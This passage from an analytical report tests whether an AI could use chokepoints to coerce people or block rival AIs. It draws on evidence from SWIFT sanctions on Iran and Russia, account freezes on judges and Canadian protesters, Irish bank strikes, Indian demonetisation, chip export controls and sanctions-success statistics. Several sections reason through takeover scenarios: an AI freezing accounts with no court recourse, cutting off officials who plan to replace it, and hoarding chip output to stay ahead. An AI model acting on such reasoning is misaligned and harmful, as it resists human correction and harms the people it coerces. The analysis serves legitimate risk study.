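### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks to comply with an EU regulation. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank. But the EU had also banned Iranian oil, and the United States was threatening banks that handled payments for it, so the figures don't show how much damage the loss of SWIFT did by itself.

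Iran kept some trade going by accepting payment in its customers' currencies. India paid for almost half of its Iranian oil in rupees, which Iran could spend only on Indian goods. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, partly to escape the sanctions. This is one of the better-known successes of sanctions, which have a mixed record. In early 2016 SWIFT reconnected most of the Iranian banks it had cut off.

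The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again that November. European governments opposed this, and Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to let their firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies, before its owners closed it in 2023. The three governments couldn't get companies to use it because European firms had far more business in America than in Iran and wouldn't risk their American business.

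Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than 0.5 million at their lowest, then recovered to about 1.5 million by 2024. Small Chinese refineries with little American business to lose bought nearly all of the additional oil. This workaround took about five years, and Iran had to sell its oil at a discount.

### Russia since 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks, and Western politicians discussed removing the country from SWIFT. Russia prepared for further exclusion by building its own financial messaging system, SPFS, and moving the processing of domestic card payments to a national company. When Visa and Mastercard left the country in March 2022, Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops.

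In the same month, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on EU orders, and it later disconnected more. The EU left Gazprombank connected because member states were still buying Russian gas. Russia had saved about $640 billion in reserves, but it kept roughly half in countries that froze the money as part of their sanctions.

Foreign trade took longer to adapt than domestic payments. In 2021 Russian exporters received about 85% of their payments in dollars, euros and other currencies of countries that later imposed sanctions, according to the Bank of Russia. By 2024 the share had fallen to 19%. The Chinese yuan filled much of the gap at first and accounted for nearly half of Russia's foreign trade settlements by 2024, according to Meduza's *Russia’s plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026).

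The United States then expanded its secondary sanctions, and Chinese banks began to delay, freeze or return Russian payments. In a 2022 survey, 12% of Russian companies reported delays in international payments, and by 2024, 52% reported difficulties. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports has since halved to 22%, and roubles now make up 69% of companies' export revenue from Asia, according to Charter'97's *Bloomberg: The Kremlin Faces An Unexpected Problem* (2026).

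Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, attributes the rouble's growing share of payments to "mirror" settlement rather than to demand for roubles among Asian buyers. Suppose a Russian company sells 100 million yuan of timber in China while another Russian company buys 100 million yuan of Chinese machinery. The timber money stays in China and pays the machinery maker. The machinery importer pays the timber exporter in roubles inside Russia, and no money crosses the border.

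Matching exports with imports can replace cross-border payments only to the extent that trade is balanced. In 2024 Russia exported $129.3 billion of goods to China and imported $115.5 billion, so perfect matching would leave $13.8 billion, or about a tenth of the exports, to be paid for another way. Russia sold India $65.7 billion of goods and bought only $4.9 billion, so matching could cover only about 7% of those exports.

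Among Russia's other replacements, cryptocurrency matters more than SPFS or CIPS, China's own payment system. By April 2025, 584 organisations in 24 countries had joined SPFS, but Re: Russia considers foreign demand for it limited. About 30 Russian banks had joined CIPS by 2023, but they have to work through Chinese banks. The operators of A7A5, a digital token backed by roubles in a Russian bank, told President Putin that it had carried $68 billion in ten months of 2025, though they had an obvious reason to make the figure look large. Russia planned to legalise cryptocurrency payments for foreign trade from July 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Russia Locks in July 1 Crypto Payments Regime to Bypass Sanctions*. Vedomosti (2026) reports that in September a Russian business lobby said up to 70% of the country's cross-border transactions bypassed traditional banking channels.

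Re: Russia estimates that more than $700 billion of foreign trade runs through all these arrangements, compared with a total of about $785 billion in 2021. Estimates of their cost are less consistent. One settlement system run by large Russian banks charged about 1% on imports from China and 0.5% on exports in 2025. In July 2026 the Russian agency NIA-Federation (2026) reported that some fees for transfers to China had fallen to 0.2%. The state bank VTB said that its small and medium-sized clients sent 30% more money to China in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Prime (2026). Banks that sell these services have an interest in making them look cheap and popular.

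In June, a senior executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, gave a less flattering account, describing payment routes that are "many times more complex" and intermediary banks that reject payments without giving detailed reasons (Ma, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation*, 2026). Yuan can also run short. *Russia Faces Acute Yuan Shortage as Trade Lifeline Tightens* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the interest rate on overnight yuan loans in Moscow reached 44% in March 2026, after staying near zero for most of the previous year. That is an annual rate, so one night's loan cost about 0.12%, which a bank could afford for a few days but not for months.

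If the extra costs averaged 2%, Russia would pay about $14 billion a year on $700 billion of trade, or less than 1% of its output. This estimate excludes the discounts Russia gives on its exports and its lack of access to foreign loans. Re: Russia argues that the country now depends on China far more than it ever did on the Western financial system. Russia has escaped the Western chokepoint largely by accepting one controlled by China, which is friendlier for now.

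Nearly all these workarounds need a bank or exchange in a third country. An AI that controlled Chinese and Emirati banks as well as Western ones could block those workarounds. Barter would survive. Russian firms have exchanged flax seeds for household appliances and wheat for cars, but such deals have remained rare even with the government's encouragement.

### Judges and protesters

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, mostly over cases about Israel and Afghanistan. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking in France. A Canadian judge, Kimberly Prost, lost the use of her credit cards.

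These judges live in Europe, where the sanctions are not law, but they still depend on American firms for everyday payments. The European Central Bank found that 13 of the 20 euro-area countries relied entirely on international networks for card payments. Some European banks also avoid sanctioned customers to protect their own access to dollars. The judges cannot build their own card system, as a state can over eight years, so they have to rely on cash and friends.

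The International Criminal Court had paid its staff three months' salary in advance as a small buffer against sanctions. Its judges did not give way, at least in 2025. That July, after the first sanctions on judges, the court refused Israel's request to withdraw its arrest warrant for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

Canada cut some of its own citizens off from their bank accounts in February 2022, when lorry drivers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks. The government invoked emergency powers that let banks freeze accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding about C$8 million and released most of them within about a week. Some protesters' spouses also lost access to their money because they shared the frozen accounts. A public inquiry concluded that the freezes had encouraged protesters to leave, but police still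 had to clear the streets. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the government's use of emergency powers had been unreasonable.

Canadian banks froze protesters' accounts within days because the government told them to, and the protesters could challenge the decision in court afterwards. An AI that ran the banks' systems could freeze accounts even faster, and nobody could take it to court.

### Ireland without its main banks

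In 1970 a pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November, and they took until February 1971 to clear the backlog. People kept writing cheques although no bank would process them. Recipients held the cheques as promises to pay and sometimes passed them on to others. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) reports that about ten million cheques worth more than £3 billion changed hands in this way.

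The economist Antoin Murphy, whose 1978 study of Ireland's bank closures is the best known, argued that people could keep paying by cheque because they knew each other's finances, so shopkeepers and publicans could judge whose cheques were good. Reason reports that 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops stood in for the banks, about one for every 130 people. A publican near Dublin held thousands of pounds in cheques and wasn't worried, because he accepted them only from regulars.

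In his study of the Irish bank closure, Murphy found retail sales significantly below trend in only two of the seven months he examined, according to Krueger (2018) in *Money and Credit*. But the closure was incomplete, since the banks that closed held about 60% of deposits and those that stayed open gained business. Some firms used banks in Northern Ireland or Britain. British pounds, which Irish shops accepted at face value, replaced some of the missing cash. The government paid wages and pensions in notes.

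Norman and Zimmerman found that the arrangement also forced 60% of firms to divert staff to handling money. One builder with 10 employees spent Wednesday to Friday gathering the money for their wages and said he would otherwise have been hiring 30.

Krueger doubts that the use of cheques could have lasted much longer, because the risk grew as people accumulated them. When the banks reopened, a shop could honour its own cheques only if their total value was no more than the value of the received cheques that cleared, plus its bank deposit, cash and overdraft limit. Suppose a shop with £1,500 in the bank, no spare cash and no overdraft receives and writes £1,000 of cheques a week. If 5% of its customers' cheques bounce, it loses £50 a week, so its deposit covers the losses for 30 weeks. If 10% bounce, the deposit lasts 15 weeks. The shopkeeper can't learn how many will bounce until the banks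 reopen. In a central bank survey, about 60% of retailers either would have accepted cheques only for a limited time in a much longer closure or weren't sure how far they would have continued to accept them.

An earlier bank strike may have done more economic damage than people noticed. Lennard, Kenny and Horgan (2023), in *Banks and the Economy*, studied the three-month closure of 1966 by building a "synthetic" Ireland, a weighted average of countries whose economies had resembled Ireland's, including Norway (58%) and Britain (18%). Irish output was 6.1% below this comparison by the end of the strike and didn't catch up until 1969. Many people remember the closure as harmless because output still grew slightly.

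The 6.1% includes more than the effect of the closure. The gap opened in late 1964, when rumours of a strike caused a run on the banks, and the estimate includes everything that followed. In the same quarter Britain, which bought more than half of Ireland's exports, imposed a surcharge on imported manufactures. That may explain part of the gap, since few of the comparison countries depended on Britain as heavily.

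### India without most of its cash

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that the country's two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86% of the cash in circulation, would no longer be legal tender. People could deposit them in banks, but replacements took months to print and distribute, and in early January cash in circulation was still only about half its previous level. People left work to queue at banks, and businesses that relied on cash crumbled, according to KCUR (2019).

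*Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) measures how severe the shortage was in each district, using data on where the old notes had circulated and where the new ones went. It then compares districts, much as Fertig compared townships in Myanmar, using employment surveys and satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to be brighter where there is more economic activity.

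Employment and output in the last quarter of 2016 were about 2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, and the effect faded over the next few months. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues consider this a lower bound for the country as a whole, because a comparison between districts can't detect a loss that was the same in all of them. Even so, a 2% loss for one quarter is about half a per cent of a year's output, which is small for the sudden loss of most of a country's cash. Districts with worse shortages also adopted electronic payments faster.

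The Indian government wanted the new notes to reach people, and Indians could still pay through bank accounts, cards and phones. The Irish had lost the use of most of their banks but still had cash. In both countries, people made up for the missing kind of money partly by using the other kind.

### If every bank and card network failed at once

An AI that shut down banks and card networks everywhere would leave people with the cash they already had. Sweden, one of the countries that use cash least, has roughly 60 billion kronor in circulation, or about 5,700 kronor ($600) per person. Shared equally, that would buy more than a month's food, but many households hold no cash. The cash would also soon collect in shops, as it did in Ireland, where shopkeepers returned it to employers and customers in exchange for cheques. That would be harder in Sweden, where few people have written a cheque in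 decades and supermarket chains know much less about their customers than Irish publicans did.

Governments could fill some of the gap by ordering suppliers to continue deliveries, recording the debts on paper and promising to settle them later. People would be less willing to accept these promises if the AI had altered or destroyed the records of who owned what. Banks that keep offline copies could restore balances as of the last copy, though they would need computers the AI didn't control.

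Foreign trade would be harder to keep going if importers could not turn to foreign banks, as Irish and Russian importers did. A grain exporter would need a foreign government to guarantee payment before loading a ship, and poor countries that import much of their food would have the least to offer.

European firms avoided INSTEX to keep their access to dollars, and a worldwide payment failure would remove that reason. If everyone lost access together, every bank would have a reason to adopt the same replacement. Central banks could set up a crude one with manual records, though it would be slow and would handle only essential payments.

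An AI might therefore gain more by excluding only a few people, such as officials who planned to replace it. Everyone else's payments would still work, so they would have little reason to give up their own cards in protest. But a minister whose cards stopped working could borrow money from a colleague and still sign the order to replace the AI.

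## Chip export controls as a test of a compute chokepoint

Losing access to payments can hurt people within days, but a country could go for years without new AI chips before anyone starved. Chips matter more for the narrow version of the chokepoint claim, in which an AI only has to prevent rival AIs. The United States has tried something similar with China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China is rich, has many engineers and badly wants advanced AI, so its progress is the best available evidence on whether a chokepoint holder can keep a determined society from building advanced AI.

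### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. The manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with light-sensitive material, shines light through a patterned mask and etches away parts of the surface. It repeats this for dozens of layers over several months. Finer patterns fit more transistors on each chip. The finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Older machines can produce some of the same patterns by exposing the wafer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

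A processor also needs a very fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this from stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | All sales | None in commercial use |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | Roughly 90%, by the usual estimate | SMIC, using older machines |
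| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all; SK hynix sold more than half in 2025, the others about a fifth each | CXMT, in small quantities |

An advanced AI chip needs all of these steps, so blocking any one of them would stop most new chips from being made. The United States could use this against China because ASML and TSMC rely on American technology and their governments mostly cooperated. But American chipmakers depend on China too. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

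### A holder that also wants to sell

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its chip export controls several times. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that fell within the 2022 limits, so BIS restricted those too in 2023. It added HBM to the controls in late 2024. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. However, other parts of the supply chain have stayed open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and Chinese factories have bought many older machines from ASML and its competitors.

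American policy has also gone back and forth. Some officials want to deny China chips, while others would rather sell them and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce a worldwide licensing scheme it had inherited, and that December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. According to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, those shipments have since halted, and Chinese companies that had planned around the H200 have to revise their plans. Beijing has meanwhile pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, so American controls are only part of the reason Nvidia's sales in China collapsed.

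### What China makes for itself

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines and prints its finest patterns with older machines. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) points out that only 11 months after the 2022 controls, Huawei released a phone containing technology the controls should have kept out of its reach. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, according to Tao, but most of that capacity is for chips much simpler than AI processors.

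One of the Chinese analysts in Tao's article names the most advanced lithography machines as the remaining bottleneck. The market research firm TrendForce also thinks equipment controls still hold back China's advanced production considerably. Its analyst Joanne Chiang, quoted by Electronics360, doesn't expect a breakthrough soon but thinks Chinese chipmaking will steadily improve and expand over the next five years.

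Market share forecasts make China look more independent than it is. TrendForce expects Chinese AI chips to take 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In 2025 Chinese customers received about 4 million AI chips, including 2.2 million (55%) from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at 40%, down from 66% in 2024, and expected it to fall to 8% in 2026.

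But the domestic share can also rise because foreign chips have disappeared. Chinese companies shipped about 1.6 million AI chips in 2025. TrendForce expects shipments of their high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If their total AI chip shipments grew by 83%, they would reach about 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, a sixth fewer than in 2025. The Chinese chips are also mostly weaker than Nvidia's best.

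Memory may be an even tighter limit. Reports conflict on whether China is mass-producing HBM, but much of the conflict comes from the reports' different dates. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported in January 2026 that the two Chinese developers, CXMT and JHICC, were still at an early stage of verification and that mass production was delayed. By August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent type, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

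*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late-October Reuters report that CXMT would start producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. A month later, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026). So China can make HBM but was not yet mass-producing it in late November 2026. Huawei ships its own HBM without saying who makes it, which slightly complicates this conclusion.

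If a quarter of CXMT's chips work and 70% of SK hynix's do, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of good chips, assuming their wafers hold equal numbers of chips. It can probably afford the waste. A shortage of ordinary memory raised its revenue to 50.8 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, about eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Chinese AI companies will also buy inferior memory if they can't get anything better. But Samsung and SK hynix have moved on to the next generation, HBM4, and people familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind, according to the Korean business site The Investor.

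### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Analysts often measure large numbers of chips by the electricity they use. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 GW would power 750,000 to a million chips.

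Customs records provide some of the evidence. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the product. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade by value as Taiwan. Many of these servers may be ordinary ones that anyone can sell to China, but the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs records can't prove that any particular shipment was illegal, but the prices make a large illegal trade very likely.

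Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A company in Shanghai could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs on thousands of restricted chips without importing any. On 16 November 2026, four years after the first controls, BIS filed a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

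The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the US government's measure of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

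BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and made it harder for chip factories to accept designs that might be disguised AI chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The chip industry reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But in early December, Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

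Rented chips give a chokepoint holder far more control than chips it has sold. A company that owns smuggled chips can use them for years, until they break, whereas a data centre can cut off a tenant in minutes. If most of the world's AI developers rented their computing from a few cloud companies, an AI that ran those companies' systems could stop much of the developers' work at once. The cloud companies would then have to disconnect their machines from the AI's software and set them up again, which would be slow but wouldn't require new chips.

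### Has the gap widened?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese companies. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. Under the same policy, it forecasts a 2030 ratio of 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. A looser policy that let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers would reduce the 2030 ratio to 5 with slow growth or 3 with fast growth.

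Strict American enforcement with rapid Chinese growth would give the same ratio as loose enforcement with slow growth. These scenarios are not measurements, but they suggest that a chokepoint's effect depends increasingly on how quickly the target builds its own supply.

Chinese AI models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Tao cites a CNBC report that this gap could widen through 2027 as Nvidia chips become harder to get and efforts grow to limit distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation complicates the comparison with a misaligned AI, because Chinese developers have been able to learn from American models, while an AI that wanted to prevent rivals could refuse to answer their queries.

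TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, published in September 2026, reached a very different conclusion. Its figures come from a Morgan Stanley analysis, reported by the South China Morning Post, of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely connected to semiconductors.

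Those figures count companies trying to remove a bottleneck, and a company can raise money to develop a chipmaking machine years before it has one that works. TechRadar also suggests that China might no longer need American hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese buyers paying billions of dollars for smuggled Nvidia chips.

Analysts also dispute how much of this investment the controls caused. According to the think tank CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance while making limited progress towards their own goals. FDD (2025), a think tank that supports targeted controls, replies that self-reliance was Communist Party doctrine long before the controls. Both arguments have some force. Beijing had set out its goals years earlier in the Made in China 2025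 plan, as the German broadcaster DW notes, but Chinese companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips while they could still get Nvidia's.

The two sides are partly describing different periods. Controls can widen the gap in computing power for several years while the target country builds its own chip industry, which later narrows it. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. The length of the delay is uncertain because nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come without the controls. But the controls haven't kept China from building advanced AI, and an AI that needed to prevent any rival from emerging would need much more effective control.

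### Installed chips and falling costs

Even a complete halt to new chips would leave the existing ones running. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which was close to the best American models when it came out in late 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. Those figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments, but China received nearly 2,000 times as many AI chips in 2025 alone. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, about 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten.

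Developers also keep finding ways to do more with each chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 77 after one year and 6 after two. In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

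The cost of running AI models would probably fall more slowly if chip production stopped, because some of the savings come from newer chips and some from training small models with the help of larger ones. The estimates also cover only the cost of running models, not of training new ones. But even a much slower decline would let people with old chips match today's AI within a few years.

These improvements help people most if the AI needs to keep everyone below some fixed level of ability. They help less if the AI only has to stay ahead, because it can use them on its own chips.

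### How long rebuilding would take

TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to volume production there in late 2024, although it had ASML's machines, experienced staff and the support of the US and Taiwanese governments. TSMC builds faster in Taiwan. In an emergency, people could speed up permits and construction, but they would still have to install and tune hundreds of machines.

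Replacing ASML would take longer. The company worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers sold products made with it in 2019, but anyone starting again would know that the method works and could hire people who have built the machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had a prototype that generated EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

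People could make useful chips without waiting for EUV, though, since SMIC already makes AI processors without it. Factories in many countries have older machines, and some could probably switch to making simple AI processors within a year or two. Restoring the most advanced production from nothing might take five to ten years. Lee's guess that it could take decades assumed everybody in the industry had vanished, and an AI that seized the factories' computers would not cause that.

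### An AI in the American position

An AI could enforce a chip cut-off more single-mindedly than the United States has. American officials have to consider Nvidia's sales, Chinese retaliation and elections. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department restricted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the reports came out. An AI would have no revenue to protect and might never grant a licence.

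The United States has customs officers, courts and allied governments to help enforce its chip export controls, yet large numbers of restricted chips reached China anyway. An AI that controlled only factory or cloud software would have nobody to search a warehouse. Some of the people who made and transported its new chips might also divert them to its opponents.

The AI would also face a much stronger opponent than China. Chinese companies have had to work mostly without the experience of TSMC, ASML and SK hynix. If an AI took control of those three companies' systems, their engineers would help everyone else rebuild.

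A shortage of new chips would give the public less reason to resist than a blackout would. In 2021 a shortage of ordinary chips kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles, and buyers waited months for cars, but nobody lost their food supply. An AI that blocked only AI chips would cause even less hardship, and many people might hardly notice that it had disenfranchised them.

Whether the AI's advantage in chips could last depends on what it does with the factories. Suppose the AI controls 10 million chips, everyone else has 5 million, and the factories make 5 million a year. If the AI destroys the factories, it keeps its 2 to 1 advantage only until people rebuild. If it keeps all the output for itself, after four years it has 30 million chips, six times as many as everyone else, and people can overtake it only by making chips faster than it does.

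## Statistical studies of sanctions, blockades and military threats

Governments impose most sanctions to make another government change its behaviour, whereas the American chip controls can hold back Chinese AI whether or not Beijing agrees to anything. An AI that withheld electricity or payments to stop people replacing it would also be trying to change behaviour, so the record of sanctions and military threats is useful evidence on whether people give in. Researchers have coded well over a thousand cases, and their estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from 4% to 56%.

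### How researchers count successes

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 cases of sanctions that began between 1914 and 2000. They left out ordinary trade disputes and say they probably missed many cases between smaller countries. They scored each case out of 4 on two scales: how far the government imposing the sanctions (the "sender") got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both scales.

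South Africa counts as a success because apartheid ended (4) and sanctions made a substantial contribution (3), and multiplying the two scores gives 12. Haiti in the early 1990s scores only 4 and counts as a failure. Its military ruler lost power, which also earns a 4, but the sanctions earn a 1 because they drove people to flee to the United States.

By this measure, about a third of sanctions succeed. The scores depend heavily on historians' conclusions about each case, and a score of 9 means only that the sender got part of what it wanted and that sanctions helped.

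In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reexamined the 40 successes that the 1990 edition of the same study reported among 115 cases, and accepted only five. Pape argues that direct or indirect use of military force settled 18 of the others. In eight, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession the sender demanded. Six weren't sanctions by Pape's definition, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate of about 4%. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

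Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions help, often when combined with warships or covert action, while Pape asked whether they work by themselves. Pape's question better fits an AI that controls a payment network but has no army.

Pape also separates sanctions from economic warfare, which aims to weaken an opponent and doesn't need its consent. The chip controls and the narrow version of the chokepoint claim both fit his description of economic warfare. A low success rate for sanctions is therefore evidence against the broad version, in which people have to obey, but much weaker evidence about the narrow one.

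Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) searched news archives and newspaper indexes for *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* and found 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. In 567 of them, governments threatened sanctions but never imposed any. Their dataset, TIES, allows several definitions of success.

| What counts as success | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
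|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, at least partly | 27% | 38% |
| The sender does better out of the outcome than the target | 32% | 44% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% | 56% |

The same data can therefore support claims that sanctions usually fail or that they usually work. The results also depend on which cases are included. Almost half of the TIES cases are purely about trade, where the target may be giving up a tariff rather than territory. Of the 186 cases between 2000 and 2005 that were unrelated to trade, 71 came from a single American campaign of threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court.

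The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger still, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 in the release described by Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025). Its creators have put the success rate of sanctions at 30 to 50%, according to Exel Magazine.

### Targets that give in early

Governments that fear sanctions most tend to give in before anyone imposes them. Suppose 100 governments are each considering something that a powerful neighbour dislikes. Sixty drop the idea because they expect retaliation, leaving no record. The other forty go ahead and are threatened. Twenty of them back down, and the neighbour sanctions the remaining twenty, five of which eventually yield. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 5 out of 20, or 25%. A study that included threats would find 25 out of 40, or about 63%. But the neighbour got its way with 85 of the 100, including the 60 that neither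 study would count.

Morgan and colleagues collected data on threats partly for this reason. By their loosest definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. If unresolved cases count as failures, threats that senders never carried out succeeded in 46% of cases (262 of 567), and imposed sanctions succeeded in 37% (314 of 845).

No database can record the first sixty governments in the example. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device, and most countries do neither. The law is clearly not the reason in every case, so Morgan and colleagues count only explicit threats and countries that broke the rules. Some of the countries they leave out may have obeyed out of fear, but nobody can tell which.

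If an AI held a chokepoint, governments that never tried to replace it because they feared a blackout would look the same to outside observers as governments that were happy with it.

Other selection effects make sanctions look weaker than they are. Hufbauer and colleagues note that leaders often impose sanctions to satisfy voters or show resolve, with little hope of changing the target's behaviour. Databases list those cases as failures, although the sender hardly tried. An AI would have no voters to impress, so it would presumably make fewer threats for show.

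### Military threats from 1918 to 2001

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases of what Schelling called compellence, in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change or face military force. Sechser included bluffs, because targets couldn't know at the time that they were bluffs, but excluded threats made during a war. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Other estimates are somewhat lower, such as the 35% rate for compellence in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025).

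Stronger challengers succeeded less often than weaker ones. Challengers succeeded 36% of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than their targets did, and 60% of the time when they spent less. Nuclear powers that threatened countries without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes. These comparisons don't adjust for other factors, and a weak state may threaten a stronger one only when it has unusually good reasons to expect success.

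Sechser's own explanation is that a country resists a strong neighbour to protect its reputation, because giving in may invite more demands. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser summarises this as targets hoping to deter powerful states that "cannot credibly commit to self-restraint". The strong state could compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return. But in *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, and so offer too little.

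Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* describes a related "assurance dilemma". The more believable a threat is, the less believable the promise not to punish a target that complies. Pauly estimates that strong states prevail only about a third of the time.

Strong states may also ask for too much. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models a threat as a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and shows that more powerful challengers make riskier demands. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries dispute something worth 100 and will fight for all of it if the target refuses the demand. War would do the target between 0 and 40 worth of damage, with every amount equally likely, and the challenger doesn't know how much.

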